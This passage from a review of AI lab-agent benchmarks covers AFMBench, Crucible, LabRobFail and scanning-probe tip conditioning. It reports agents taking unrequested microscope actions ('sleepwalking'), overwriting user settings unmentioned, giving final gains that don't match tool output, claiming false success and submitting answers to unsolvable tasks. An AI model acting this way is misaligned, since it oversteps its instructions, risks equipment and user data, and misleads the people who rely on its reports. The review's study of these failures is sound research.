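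The weighting also makes the scores easy to misread. In principle, an agent could reach 70% without achieving the scientific goal at all. The main results use this weighted score, so they don't show how many experiments succeeded:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 72.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Codex CLI | not tested | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Pi | 82.2% | 81.4% | 59.0% |
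| Hermes | 77.9% | 85.2% | not tested |
| Factory Droid | 69.4% | 68.0% | not tested |

Changing the harness changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 17 percentage points, more than the gap between most of the models. GPT-6 Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol in both harnesses that ran the two models, although it ranked higher in both when Dai and colleagues averaged ranks over all 11 task groups. A laboratory choosing between the two by overall rank would have picked the weaker model for this kind of work. The evidence is limited, however, because each combination of model and harness ran only 10 to 30 cases per task group, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

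Step 5 depends on the agent knowing when it has seen enough, and another task in the benchmark suggests that agents judge this badly. Agents had to identify a partly hidden object by moving a camera around it. They should have taken more views when more of the object was hidden, but Dai and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of views and how much was hidden. Agents stopped too early on hard cases and took more views than they needed on easy ones.

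### Recognising that something went wrong

An agent must notice a fault before it can recover from it. *Words to World* combines noticing and recovering in one score, while *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests noticing separately. It uses more than 20,000 recordings, generated in a simulated chemistry laboratory, of a robot arm doing tasks such as pouring from a flask or opening a drying oven. Each recording shows either a success or one of 11 types of failure, including a beaker that slips, a skipped step and a gripper that closes beside its target.

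The team produced these failures in three ways. They added random errors to the arm's planned positions and made some gripper commands fail. They reordered or removed steps, or swapped the object that the arm should handle. They also altered the physics, by changing properties such as friction, mass and viscosity according to the rule

new value = normal value × (1 + δ)

where δ is a random number between −α and α, and every number in that range is equally likely.

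In the main test, the models receive still images from several cameras in chronological order but don't control the arm. They answer six questions: which actions the task consists of, whether anything went wrong, in which frame, how serious it was, what type of failure it was and how to correct it. GPT-5.4 was right about whether something had gone wrong in 52% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. It found the correct frame in 16%. None of the other six general-purpose models exceeded 60% on the yes-or-no question.

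Wang and colleagues then trained a small model on their own recordings, and it scored 91% on detecting failures and 77% on finding the frame. So the skill can be learned from such images, at least for the faults and surroundings covered in training. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar scenes, the model's scores fell to 71% and 41%.

The model also supervised two robot-control systems, suggesting corrections as they worked. Success rates rose in all eight combinations of system and task, by 4 to 16 percentage points, or one to four extra successes in the 25 trials of each combination. The best result on pouring was still 48%, so detecting a failure solved only a small part of the problem.

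### Published measurements in place of a simulated reaction

Simulating a robot arm is easier than simulating chemistry, where nobody can reliably calculate the yield of an arbitrary reaction. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using reactions that chemists have already run. The benchmark has 1,078 tasks from across chemical research, most of them computational, and agents can use 75 specialised tools. Two groups of tasks stand in for laboratory work.

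In one group, the agent turns a written procedure from a patent into a structured protocol, and it can run the steps in a simulator of a liquid-handling robot to check that they are feasible. The score measures how closely the agent's protocol agrees with a reference protocol. The 14 models scored between 0.63 and 0.72, the narrowest spread in the benchmark.

In the other group, the agent searches for the reaction conditions that give the highest yield. It chooses a set of conditions, receives the yield that chemists measured for them, and decides what to try next until its budget of experiments runs out. The score is

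(y − r) / (m − r)

where y is the best yield the agent found, m is the best yield available and r is the best yield that random choices would be expected to find with the same number of experiments. If random choices would reach 70%, the best available yield is 90% and the agent finds 80%, it scores 0.5. An agent that does no better than random scores 0.

Ling-3.0-Flash came first on this search with 0.46, although it ranked twelfth of 14 on the whole benchmark. GLM-5.3, first overall, scored 0.33. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the overall score and the search score is about −0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. With so few models, this could be chance, but it doesn't support choosing a model for this work by its overall score. The 14 models included none from the Claude, Gemini, GPT-5 or GPT-6 families.

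Liu and colleagues found a likely reason in Suzuki–Miyaura couplings, reactions that need a helper molecule called a ligand. In most of these tasks, the simple ligand triphenylphosphine gave the highest average yield. The three models with the best overall scores tended to start with two other ligands, XPhos and SPhos, and rarely tried triphenylphosphine. Their prior assumptions about the chemistry apparently kept them from running the experiment that would have corrected those assumptions.

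Agents in *Crucible* were also reluctant to accept unwelcome results in molecular design tasks. Seven of these tasks have no solution, and the correct response is to say so. Agents submitted a molecule anyway in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that one of the requirements was impossible to meet. The tools ran correctly in these tasks, so a benchmark that only injects tool faults would miss this weakness.

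### The gap between simulation and real equipment

All simulated tests face the objection that a simulator contains only what its developers put in. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their web pages cannot fully reproduce hardware delays, uncertain calibration or the ways real instruments fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their images differ from those of a real laboratory.

Random noise doesn't remove this limit, because it follows a rule that somebody chose. Suppose the normal friction between gripper and glass is 0.4 and α is 0.25. The simulated friction will always lie between 0.3 and 0.5, however many recordings the team makes, but a wet beaker might be far more slippery. The random errors in the arm's position average zero, so the simulated arm misses to the left about as often as to the right, whereas a real arm with a bent gripper misses on the same side every time.

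The objection is a little too strong for simulators that calculate physical forces, since these can produce failures that nobody scheduled. In one of Dai and colleagues' tasks, agents build structures from simulated LEGO bricks, and a brick that is a few millimetres out of place can slip and disturb its neighbours. In one case, the simulated contact between the parts caused a pair of bricks to drift about 21 mm. GPT-6 treated the movement as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. But such a simulator can only combine the mechanisms it includes. If it leaves out evaporation, it cannot reproduce the warm vial from the first section, whose solvent disappears between doses.

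The direct way to measure how much these omissions matter is to run the same agents on the same tasks in a simulator and on the real equipment. None of the four papers reports such a comparison, so they do not show how well agents' performance levels or rankings transfer from a simulated laboratory to a physical one.

The closest evidence is the drop that Wang and colleagues measured with new objects and scenes. Accuracy in finding the failed frame fell from 77% to 41%, even though both sets of recordings came from simulation. New scenes alone lowered accuracy by only 3 points and new objects alone by 17, so the combined loss was larger than the sum of the two. A real laboratory changes the objects, scene, cameras and faults all at once, so a further loss is likely. Its size is unknown, and a general-purpose model that never trained on the simulator might lose less.

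A simulated score can also underestimate how well an agent would do in a real laboratory. The simulated biology laboratory gives the agent camera images but not the true volumes, whereas a real laboratory could put a balance under the plate to estimate them by weight. An agent that cannot drag a slider in a browser might do well with an instrument that accepts typed commands.

### The case for simulators

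Zou and colleagues argue that testing agents directly on high-precision instruments is impractical because it is expensive, risky, hard to arrange and hard to repeat. In their main experiment, twelve agents each attempted 96 subtasks twice, for a total of about 2,300 runs. At ten minutes per run, this would require 16 days of continuous use on real instruments, not counting the samples or repairs.

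Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds half the time, 25 trials measure its success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 2,500 trials reduce that to 1 point. Few laboratories could afford thousands of trials with real samples, but a team can run them in a simulator. The team can also give every agent the same fault at the same step, so that no agent scores higher because it faced easier faults.

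A simulator also provides an exact record of what happened. After a partial transfer, the scoring program reads the true volume from memory. At a real bench, someone would have to measure the volume with an instrument that has its own errors, so the agent's mistakes could be hard to tell from measurement errors. *LabRobFail* uses this advantage by pairing recordings of a success and a failure under otherwise identical conditions.

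Some mistakes are too dangerous to stage with real equipment. Wang and colleagues count breaches of laboratory protocol, including hazardous mixtures, as safety failures. A simulated arm can pick up the wrong reagent hundreds of times without hurting anyone, so simulation is the sensible place to test whether an agent notices the error.

These advantages are greatest when the aim is to find weaknesses. If an agent dispenses the full dose again when a simulated transfer may or may not have worked, a laboratory has good reason not to let it control a real pipette. An agent that checks the well first has passed a necessary test, but only for the faults that the simulator includes.

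## AFMBench: scoring agents on a real atomic force microscope

AFMBench consists of 100 tasks for agents that control a real atomic force microscope, so its scores do not depend on a simulator's accuracy. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) used it to compare four language models, with three trials of each task.

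### How the microscope works

An atomic force microscope maps the height of a surface with a sharp tip at the end of a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam. The tip moves across the sample line by line. When it meets a bump, the cantilever's bending changes, and a light detector registers this. A controller then adjusts the tip's height until the bending returns to a chosen level, called the setpoint. The software records these adjustments as the height of the surface at each point.

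Three numbers, the P, I and D gains, set how strongly the controller reacts. If they are too low, the tip fails to follow the surface, and if they are too high, the controller amplifies electrical noise, which appears in the image. The microscope scans each line forwards and backwards, and the two profiles should match if the gains are right.

The microscope can also measure friction from the sideways force on the tip. This force reverses when the tip changes direction, so the software calculates

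friction = (forward reading − backward reading) / 2

If the true friction is 4 units and the detector reads 1 unit too high, the two readings are 5 and −3, and the formula gives 4. A constant offset therefore cancels, but a wrong detector gain or a change in the tip's shape does not.

### From a request to a moving tip

The system that connects the language models to the microscope is called AILA, short for Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant. It divides the work between a planner and two further agents. The AFM Handler controls the microscope, and the Data Handler analyses the images. All three run on the same language model but have different instructions and tools. If a user asks for an image 100 nanometres wide and its average roughness, a successful run goes roughly as follows:

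1. The planner reads the request and passes it to the AFM Handler.
2. The AFM Handler searches a database of short code samples taken from the microscope's documentation, and finds the ones for setting the image size and starting a scan.
3. It changes the image width and height in the sample code to 100 nanometres and sends the code to a program that runs it.
4. The code moves the tip and records the image. The program returns either a success message or a description of the error, in which case the agent can correct the code and try again, up to a limit of 20 attempts.
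5. The AFM Handler writes "NEED HELP", which passes the task to the Data Handler. That agent opens the saved image and calculates the roughness.
6. The Data Handler writes "FINAL ANSWER" and the run ends.

The success message in step 4 means only that the code ran without an error. The agent would receive the same message even if the tip were blunt or the image blurred. The language models in this study worked only with text, so they had to write code or call a tool to learn anything about the image.

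### The tasks and the scores

Half of the 100 tasks are documentation tasks, in which the agent only has to find and adapt the right code, for example to withdraw the tip or set the image width to 200 nanometres. Another 14 require only image analysis, and 10 require only calculation. Most of the rest combine these skills. For example, one task is to take two images of different sizes at the same place and compare their friction and roughness.

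Researchers graded each trial by checking the microscope's software and reading the log of the agent's actions. They compared roughness and friction values with those from a separate analysis program. A correct trial scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and an incorrect one 0. A trial counted as incorrect if the agent took experimental steps the user hadn't requested, even if it also did what the user wanted.

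| Model | Average score | Trials that failed | Most common error, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 29.0% | Faulty code, 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 51.6% | Wrong agent chosen, 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | 60.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% | 66.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |

GPT-4o scored 88.3% on documentation tasks, 56.7% on calculation and 33.3% on analysis. Its score fell to 36.7% on tasks that combined documentation with calculation, and to 23.3% on those that combined documentation with analysis. Besides writing faulty code, it went beyond or against its instructions in 5.7% of trials, chose the wrong agent in 1.3% and chose the wrong tool in 0.3%.

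GPT-4o did best at sending commands to the microscope, so these results don't suggest that the agent copes with software but fails with hardware. Many analysis tasks start from a saved file and don't involve the microscope. In one of them, the agent has to open an image and count the squares in a grid. A person can do this at a glance, but a model that works only with text has to write a program for it.

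### Whether the same tasks fail each time

Mandal and colleagues define success in two ways. In one passage, a task is successful only if all three trials succeed. In another, the success rate is the average score over the trials, including half marks. The published percentages must be averages, because the first rule could only produce multiples of 2% for the 50 documentation tasks, whereas 88.3% corresponds to 132.5 points from 150 trials. They probably used the first rule to select the tasks for the efficiency figures, such as the average number of steps.

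The paper does not report the share of tasks that succeeded in all three trials (pass^3, from the first section), but its other figures limit the possible values. GPT-4o averaged 65% and failed 29% of trials, which implies that about 12% of its trials earned half marks and 59% were fully correct. If every trial had the same independent 59% chance of being fully correct, about 21 of the 100 tasks would succeed all three times. If the same tasks fell short in every trial, the number could be as high as 59.

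The true figure is probably well above 21, because GPT-4o's results depended so much on the type of task. It scored 88.3% on the documentation half, so its average on the other half must have been about 42%. This dependence on task type is even clearer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which never called the Data Handler in a run that counted as successful, although 52 of the tasks involve it. The team also set the models' temperature to zero, so each model chose its most probable next word, which makes repeated trials more alike.

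Clustered errors like these are easier to manage than random ones. A laboratory could let such an agent change settings and take images, and have a person do the analysis.

### Why Claude fell behind

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led other models in earlier tests that asked questions about materials science, but on AFMBench it scored almost 20 percentage points below GPT-4o. Mandal and colleagues conclude that a model that answers questions well in a field will not necessarily perform well as an agent in that field.

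Claude scored 85.3% on documentation tasks, only three points below GPT-4o. Almost all of the gap between them therefore came from the other half of the benchmark, where Claude's average works out to about 6%. Claude's most common error was sending work to the wrong agent. For instance, when a user asked how many squares were in a saved image, Claude gave the task to the AFM Handler, which began searching the microscope's documentation for a way to open the file.

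AILA's design may have suited GPT-4o better, and Claude might have done well in another harness. The team checked this by connecting Claude to the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to software. According to the supplement to *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, Claude scored 37% on ten tasks with this protocol and 43% on the same tasks with the original framework. The team therefore attributes Claude's weak performance to the model.

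A separate test on ten tasks supports that explanation. When the researchers gave all the tools to a single agent instead of dividing the work between two, GPT-4o's score fell from 70% to 58%, while the other models' scores hardly changed. If Claude's only difficulty had been choosing between two agents, its score should have risen.

But neither test rules out the instructions as a cause. The second framework used the same system prompt and tool descriptions, and the team reports its results only for Claude, so we don't know how the models rank in it. AILA was also very sensitive to wording. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o had to measure friction at six setpoints between 0.2 and 1.2 volts and plot the results. When the request included the phrases "NEED HELP" and "FINAL ANSWER" in capitals, it completed the whole experiment, in 39 steps and less than six minutes. When the phrases were in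 lower case or missing, it completed only part of the experiment. Mandal and colleagues list one outcome for each wording, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The fall in Claude's ranking is good evidence against choosing a laboratory agent by its scores on a question-answering test. It is weaker evidence about tool-use benchmarks, because the earlier tests did not ask the models to choose and combine tools. A software benchmark that tested this skill might have revealed Claude's difficulty without a microscope.

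### Sleepwalking

Mandal and colleagues use "sleepwalking" for actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In their main example, the user told GPT-4o to change the cantilever to a model named Dyn190Al in the microscope's software. The agent changed the setting. Then, without being asked, it looked up the code for bringing the tip towards the sample, ran it and started a scan. In its final message, it listed all three actions as though the user had requested them.

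A tip can hit the sample if nobody has prepared the microscope for an approach. A benchmark that checked only the cantilever setting at the end would have passed this run. No command returned an error, so an alarm triggered by error messages would not have gone off.

The team suggests that the agent may act from memory rather than from the instruction. AILA's prompt may also be a source of the behavior. It lists the steps for capturing an image as setting the parameters, approaching the tip if directed to, and scanning. The agent followed the same sequence after a request that called for only one setting, so it may have treated the list as a routine to complete.

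Extra actions can also spoil data without endangering the tip. In another log from Mandal and colleagues, a user asks the agent to start a scan. The agent first retrieves a code sample that contains example values and a comment to change only the requested parameters. It then applies the example values for the image size, the number of lines, the setpoint and two of the controller gains, brings the tip to the sample and starts the scan. A user who had spent an hour tuning those settings would have lost them. In its final message, the agent reports that it set the parameters, but not that it overwrote the user's values.

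To protect the instrument, the team left laser alignment, factory calibration and other sensitive operations out of the code database. This could not have stopped the unrequested approach, because the database still included code for tip movements, which almost every experiment requires. The researchers considered having a person approve risky actions but decided against it because it would slow the system down. Another option is a check in ordinary code that permits an approach only when the user has asked for one or for an image. The APEXA team's trials with motor commands suggest that such a check would be more dependable than a stricter prompt.

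### What the benchmark leaves out

AFMBench uses a real microscope, but its tasks seldom test how an agent handles physical problems. Mandal and colleagues did not deliberately introduce faults, and people did part of the preparation because AILA could not move the sample stage or align the laser. An agent could therefore score well without noticing a loose sample or a worn tip.

The scoring can also miss errors in the image itself. The graders compared an agent's roughness value with one from a separate program, which tested whether the agent had analysed its data correctly. But a blunt tip cannot reach the bottom of narrow grooves, so it makes a rough surface look smoother, and both programs would calculate the same wrong roughness from the same image. Only a reference sample or a fresh tip would reveal the error.

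An agent's final report also needs checking, as one demonstration outside the benchmark shows. The agent was tuning the controller to image fine steps on graphite. In the log that Mandal and colleagues published, the tuning tool returns gains of about 177, 8,338 and 0.007, but the agent's final message gives them as 209, 6,623 and 0.011. The log omits some earlier steps, so the second set may come from another tuning run. If it doesn't, the agent fabricated the settings. Comparing the final message with the last tool output would have flagged the mismatch.

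The four models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The best score on WorkBench has more than doubled since March 2024, and better programming alone would probably remove many of GPT-4o's errors on AFMBench. Current models can also read images directly. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor estimate of how a current agent would perform, and the next section covers 2026 models on a related microscope. A rerun of AFMBench would also need new tasks, because newer models may have seen the answers in training. *Automated Atomic Force Microscopy Using Large Language Models* presented the benchmark in 2024, and the tasks and complete logs are public.

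### Agents that learn from users

A study at Argonne National Laboratory tested some abilities that AFMBench leaves out, including reading an image and acting on it. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) gave agents three tasks on an X-ray nanoprobe, which scans a sample with a very narrow X-ray beam, and three on a robot that makes thin polymer films.

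In the easiest nanoprobe task, the agent had to scan a 100 by 100 micrometre area and work out the start and end positions itself. In the hardest, it received two images of the same area. It had to find a particle that was bright in one image and stood apart from its neighbours in the other, read the particle's coordinates from the axes and move the beam there. Only OpenAI's o3 did this consistently over four trials. GPT-4o was good at turning written instructions into commands but often misread the axes.

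The robot tasks ranged from moving a vial to making a complete film. For the film, the agent had to find the best conditions in a scientific paper (90 °C and a coating speed of 1 millimetre per second) and then put dozens of basic robot commands in the right order. A person approved the code before the robot ran it. Without help, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could move the vial, but every model did much worse on the longer tasks.

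Vriza and colleagues then let users correct the agents. The software stored each correction with the problem it solved and retrieved it when a similar request came up. Every model performed better on the robot as a result. At the nanoprobe, corrections helped the agents call the right functions but did little to help them read images. The gains on the robot may partly reflect recall, since an agent can reuse a stored sequence when the same task returns. That is useful in a laboratory that repeats its procedures, but it is not evidence that the agent could handle an unfamiliar procedure.

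The ranking of the models changed from task to task here as well. o3's runs failed on the simple job of moving a vial because it often invented commands and overcomplicated the routine, but it did better than the other models on the complete film once it had received corrections. A laboratory that tested only the vial task would therefore have rejected the best model for the full experiment.

Six tasks are too few to estimate how often such reversals occur, and the study, like AFMBench, did not introduce faults on purpose. Vriza and colleagues acknowledge that drift and other hardware changes would still require regular calibration. Stored corrections could even cause errors. If the instrument drifts, a note about where to find the vial holder becomes wrong, though a note about which command starts a scan remains valid.

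## Preparing the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope

AFMBench did not test whether agents could deal with a worn tip. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Boston College in which the agents' whole task was to repair the tip, a job that can take a human expert hours.

### Why the last atoms matter

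A scanning tunnelling microscope can show the individual atoms of a conducting surface. It holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above the surface and applies a voltage between them. Electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and the current I depends on the distance d roughly as

I ∝ e^(−2κd)

where κ is typically about 11 per nanometre. An atom that sits 0.2 nanometres further from the surface than the foremost atom therefore carries only about 1% as much current, so nearly all the current flows through the very end of the tip. As in an atomic force microscope, a controller adjusts the tip's height, here to keep the current constant, and the software turns the adjustments into an image. If two atoms stick out equally far, every feature on the surface appears twice. If a loose cluster hangs from the tip, the image has streaks.

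*Dynamic bonding influenced by the proximity of adatoms* (2022) notes that researchers usually don't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. On gold, they can image the tip or follow a recipe to shape it. In *Robust procedure for creating and characterizing the atomic structure* (2017), a single atom on a smooth gold surface serves as a probe that images the tip. In the recipe for gold tips in *Highly reproducible low temperature scanning tunnelling microscopy and spectroscopy* (2012), a 9-volt pulse leaves a small mound of gold on the surface, and the operator then presses the tip into the mound several times. But the Boston College team used tungsten tips on iron telluride, which by their account has no such standard recipe. Silicon tips can be harder to prepare. Shaping one by contact takes anywhere from a few hours to a month, according to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling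 Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025).

Operators therefore condition a tip by trial and error, applying voltage pulses or pressing it lightly into the surface. A pulse rearranges atoms at the end of the tip. The result depends on their existing arrangement, which nobody knows, so the same pulse can sharpen the tip, blunt it or leave a cluster on it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, one pulse produced a cluster with several apexes and the next sharpened the tip.

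An agent therefore has to check the tip after every action. Suppose that each pulse has a 20% chance of producing a good tip, whatever the tip was like before. A script that fires ten pulses and then stops will end with a good tip 20% of the time, because only the last pulse counts. An agent that takes an image after each pulse and stops at the first good tip will succeed within ten pulses 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But it has to recognise a good tip, and the images can be ambiguous. Streaks may come from an unstable tip or from debris on the surface, and paired features may be real or artefacts of a doubled tip.

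Checking after each action does not require a language model. *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning* (Rashidi and Wolkow, 2018) describes software that uses a neural network to judge the tip from images of one known surface feature. In the paper's example, the software resharpened a doubled tip in three steps. The argument for a language model is that it might also handle problems that the designers of such software did not foresee.

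### States the agent knows about and states it doesn't

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of physical condition by what the agent knows about them. Public states are the settings and readings that the instrument reports, such as the voltage and the position of the scan frame. The arrangement of atoms on the tip is a hidden state that the agent expects and can try to infer from images. An unmodelled state is a hidden condition that the agent has not thought of, such as a jammed motor.

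Whether a state is unmodelled depends on the agent as well as the instrument. Once someone mentions the jam, the agent can plan around it, even though it still cannot read how far the motor moves. If no one mentions it, collecting more data may not help, because an agent that considers only two explanations, a dirty surface and a doubled tip, will become more confident in whichever fits better, even if both are wrong.

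### The harness and the apprenticeship

The team's harness is called Quailbot. The operator writes a workspace file that lists what the agent may read, change or do, and which measurements should follow each change. Quailbot's documentation, which describes an earlier version, calls this file the "automation contract" and allows a running agent to use only capabilities that it already contains. The agent has four commands: read a setting, write it, ramp it gradually or invoke a named action. A command that changes something goes through these steps:

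1. The agent chooses the command and its arguments, for example to move the tip 500 motor steps sideways.
2. The harness checks the command against the workspace file and rejects it if the file does not permit it.
3. The instrument carries out the command.
4. The harness collects the linked measurements, such as a live image, without waiting for the agent to ask.
5. The harness logs the results and adds them to the text that the agent reads before its next command. If a measurement failed, the log records the failure.

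Unlike the success messages on AFMBench, Quailbot's replies include evidence of what a command did, although the agent still has to interpret it.

A human expert first taught the agent to operate the microscope. The lessons covered how to apply voltage pulses, how to strike the surface repeatedly with the tip ("tip shaking"), and how to tell a dirty surface from a bad tip. At the start, the agent had to ask permission before it acted. It recorded the facts it learned in a memory and the general procedures in a set of skills. By the end of the experiments, the memory held 40 entries, including one describing a sequence of motor movements that is safe on this sample but dangerous on another.

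Some lessons were about effects that were not obvious from the readbacks. In its "graduation run", the agent used a ramp to reach the shaking amplitude, which made each shake last far longer than planned, and the operator corrected this. The run ended with a stable tip that resolved atoms, but the agent needed two messages from the operator to achieve this.

### Scoring a tip by its image

A good tip should show the regular spacing of the crystal's atoms. To measure this, the team used a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different spacings and directions. A square lattice appears in it as four bright peaks at known distances from the centre. The BraggZ score measures how far these peaks stand out:

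BraggZ = (1/4) × Σ (Sᵢ − B) / D, summed over the four peaks

Sᵢ is the amplitude at peak i, and B is the median amplitude of the background at the same distance from the centre. D is the background's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far its values typically are from B. If B is 10, D is 2 and the peaks are 40, 50, 50 and 60, their average excess over B is 40 and the score is 20. Iron and tellurium atoms have different spacings, so the software scores whichever set of four peaks is stronger.

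A bad tip can still get a high score. A doubled tip adds a second copy of the lattice to the image, and if the copies line up, the peaks stay strong. The average can also hide a missing direction, since two peaks that would score 92 and two that would score 0 give 46. Cheng and colleagues therefore set no pass mark, and a human expert judged each final image together with its Fourier transform. They describe no blinding, so the expert may have known which images came from agents.

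### Two successes without help

In the first unaided run, the agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and received no messages after the task prompt. The team had deliberately damaged the tip, which had a doubled apex and produced images that showed no lattice. The agent shook the tip more gently than the operator had taught it, limiting one of the controller's gains to a tenth of the taught value. When a scan showed a protrusion rising towards the tip, it withdrew the tip before the image was complete. When it later found a triangular piece of debris where it had expected a clean area, it increased its next move by half, to 3,000 motor steps. After 70.8 minutes it delivered an image that showed the lattice, and BraggZ had risen from 20.7 to 295.4.

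Part of that rise may come from different scan settings. The first image was taken at 1 volt and 10 picoamps, and the last at 0.1 volts and 200 picoamps. If the current is proportional to the voltage, the tunnelling formula implies that the tip was about 0.24 nanometres closer to the surface in the last image, and atoms show up more clearly at close range. The expert's verdict on the final image does not depend on this comparison, and no starting image in the study scored above 41.6.

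The second unaided run used Claude Opus 5 and another tungsten tip. By then, the motor that moves the tip over long distances had jammed, and the prompt included this information. The agent made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result of each, whereas every move in the run with the working motor had exceeded 1,000 steps. After 116 minutes of active operation, it delivered a tip with a BraggZ of 79.5. The expert accepted the tip, although the lattice had low contrast.

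This second tip was also spin-polarised, meaning it was sensitive to the magnetism of individual atoms. This may have been an accident, because nobody had asked the agent for such a tip and the same magnetic pattern appeared in a human expert's unsuccessful attempt with another tip. Some experiments need spin-polarised tips, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that agents might learn to make them systematically.

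GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model, received the same prompt about the jammed motor. It began with moves of 200 and 500 steps, then returned to moves of 1,000 to 3,000. It never produced a usable tip, so being told about the fault was evidently not enough. This fits the expectation that a stronger model does better in the laboratory, but there was only one run of each model, and the agent's notes may have changed between the two.

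Two successes in two attempts are also weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent with a success rate of only 22% would succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time. The runs don't show which of the two leading models is better, because both succeeded and only Claude had to work with a jammed motor.

### Three problems that the agents had to find

In three other cases, something was wrong that the agent had not been taught to expect. Noticing a problem, diagnosing its cause and recovering from it turned out to be separate abilities:

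| Problem | Noticed | Diagnosed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent tip | Yes, after a false claim of success | No, the agent suspected a second apex | No, and neither did the human expert |
| Undisclosed motor jam | Yes | No, the agent thought the tip had left the crystal | Yes, after the operator explained the jam and raised the voltage |
| No clean surface within reach | Yes | Partly, but the agent proposed a new tip | Yes, after the operator turned the sample |

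The operator bent a tungsten tip and loaded it without telling the agent. The agent soon reported that it could resolve the lattice, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent then achieved a stable tip over a clean area but still could not resolve the lattice, and it stopped after trying all its procedures.

The agent had a clue that the tip might be bent. The current kept jumping to 3 nanoamps, a sign that the tip was touching the surface, but this happened over smooth areas and not over the debris. The agent noticed this and suggested that the tip had a persistent second apex. That may have been partly right, since a bent wire could bring another part of the tip close to the surface, but the agent never considered a bend.

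It is unclear whether any agent could have made this diagnosis. If a bent tip and an ordinary double tip give the same readings, further scans cannot distinguish them. The team had optical microscope photographs that clearly show the bend, but the agent had no optical view of the tip.

The agent's failure to recover is even weaker evidence against it, because the operator, who knew about the bend, took over and could not obtain a full image of the lattice within a reasonable time either. The operator's best result showed lattice peaks in only one direction, but with a BraggZ of 46.0 it would have looked better than any of the starting images by score alone.

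**The undisclosed jam.** When the motor first jammed, the agent noticed that moving the tip gave odd results. It guessed that the tip had travelled off the crystal and onto the glue holding the crystal, so it commanded longer moves. It later realised that its record contained only the steps it had commanded, not the distance the tip had travelled, but it still did not identify the jam.

The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. The agent commanded another 6,000 steps in one direction. Cheng and colleagues later compared surface defects in images taken before and after these commands, and found that the tip had moved about 6.5 nanometres. That is roughly a thousandth of a nanometre per step, so the motor was still jammed. The agent nevertheless went on to prepare a tip that passed the expert's inspection.

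The agent could probably have diagnosed the jam, unlike the bend. The measurement of 6.5 nanometres came from live scans, the kind of image the harness gives the agent. If the motor had moved the tip off the crystal, the old defects would have disappeared, whereas with a jam they would have stayed almost where they were. An agent that tracked the defects could have told the two apart if the images before and after each move were clear enough.

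Even with a correct diagnosis, the agent could not have applied the remedy itself. The software can change the drive voltage, but the team had disabled this control in the workspace for safety, so the agent could only have asked for help. A limit enforced in code, like those the APEXA team tested for motor commands, might have let the agent raise the voltage to a maximum of 180 volts.

The operator replaced the bent tip with a new, straight one and started another run. The agent conditioned the tip and judged that it had improved, but found impurities everywhere it scanned. After 222 minutes it gave up and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a new region. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild shake and no pulses.

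The tip had therefore probably been almost ready, so replacing it, as the agent advised, would have wasted a good tip. The agent could not have turned the sample, because that adjustment is mechanical and has no software control. The adjustment also wasn't mentioned in the workspace file, the lessons or the agent's memory. A shared software interface, such as Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, would not have helped, because it can only pass on controls that the instrument already has.

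The apprenticeship may have contributed to the wrong diagnoses. Cheng and colleagues observe that the agents reverted to explanations they had learned during it, such as a multiple apex, a dirty surface or a landing on glue. These are sensible first guesses on this microscope. The same lessons probably helped the two unaided runs succeed, so those runs don't show what an untaught agent could do or how a taught one would perform in another laboratory.

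### Agents that found the cause

Other agents have diagnosed faults in real equipment. One aligned a crystal for X-ray measurements at SLAC, a national laboratory in California. Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026) reports that the agent met an unexpected problem with a motor that orients the sample, worked around it and applied what it had learned in later steps. Cheng and colleagues describe the fault as a motor offset that the agent identified and corrected.

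An offset is easier to diagnose than a jam if the sample can serve as a standard. Suppose the agent knows that a crystal should produce X-ray spots at motor angles of 30 and 45 degrees, but finds them at 30.5 and 45.5. A constant error of half a degree explains both readings, and the agent can subtract it from every later command. Northeastern's account gives no such figures. It comes from one researcher's university and describes a practice experiment on real equipment, so it is evidence that an agent can make such a diagnosis, but not of how reliably it can do so.

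*AIMS* (Qiu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that operates a microwave microscope near absolute zero. Cooling can shift the microscope's tip by hundreds of micrometres, so the agent has to find the sample again. The team printed gold arrows around the sample position, and software estimates the tip's location by matching each scan to a photograph of the arrows. In one test, the tip started about 500 micrometres away, and the agent brought it within the required 150 micrometres in six scans.

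The third scan was poor, and the estimated position was visibly wrong. The software also calculates the uncertainty of each estimate,

σ = √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)

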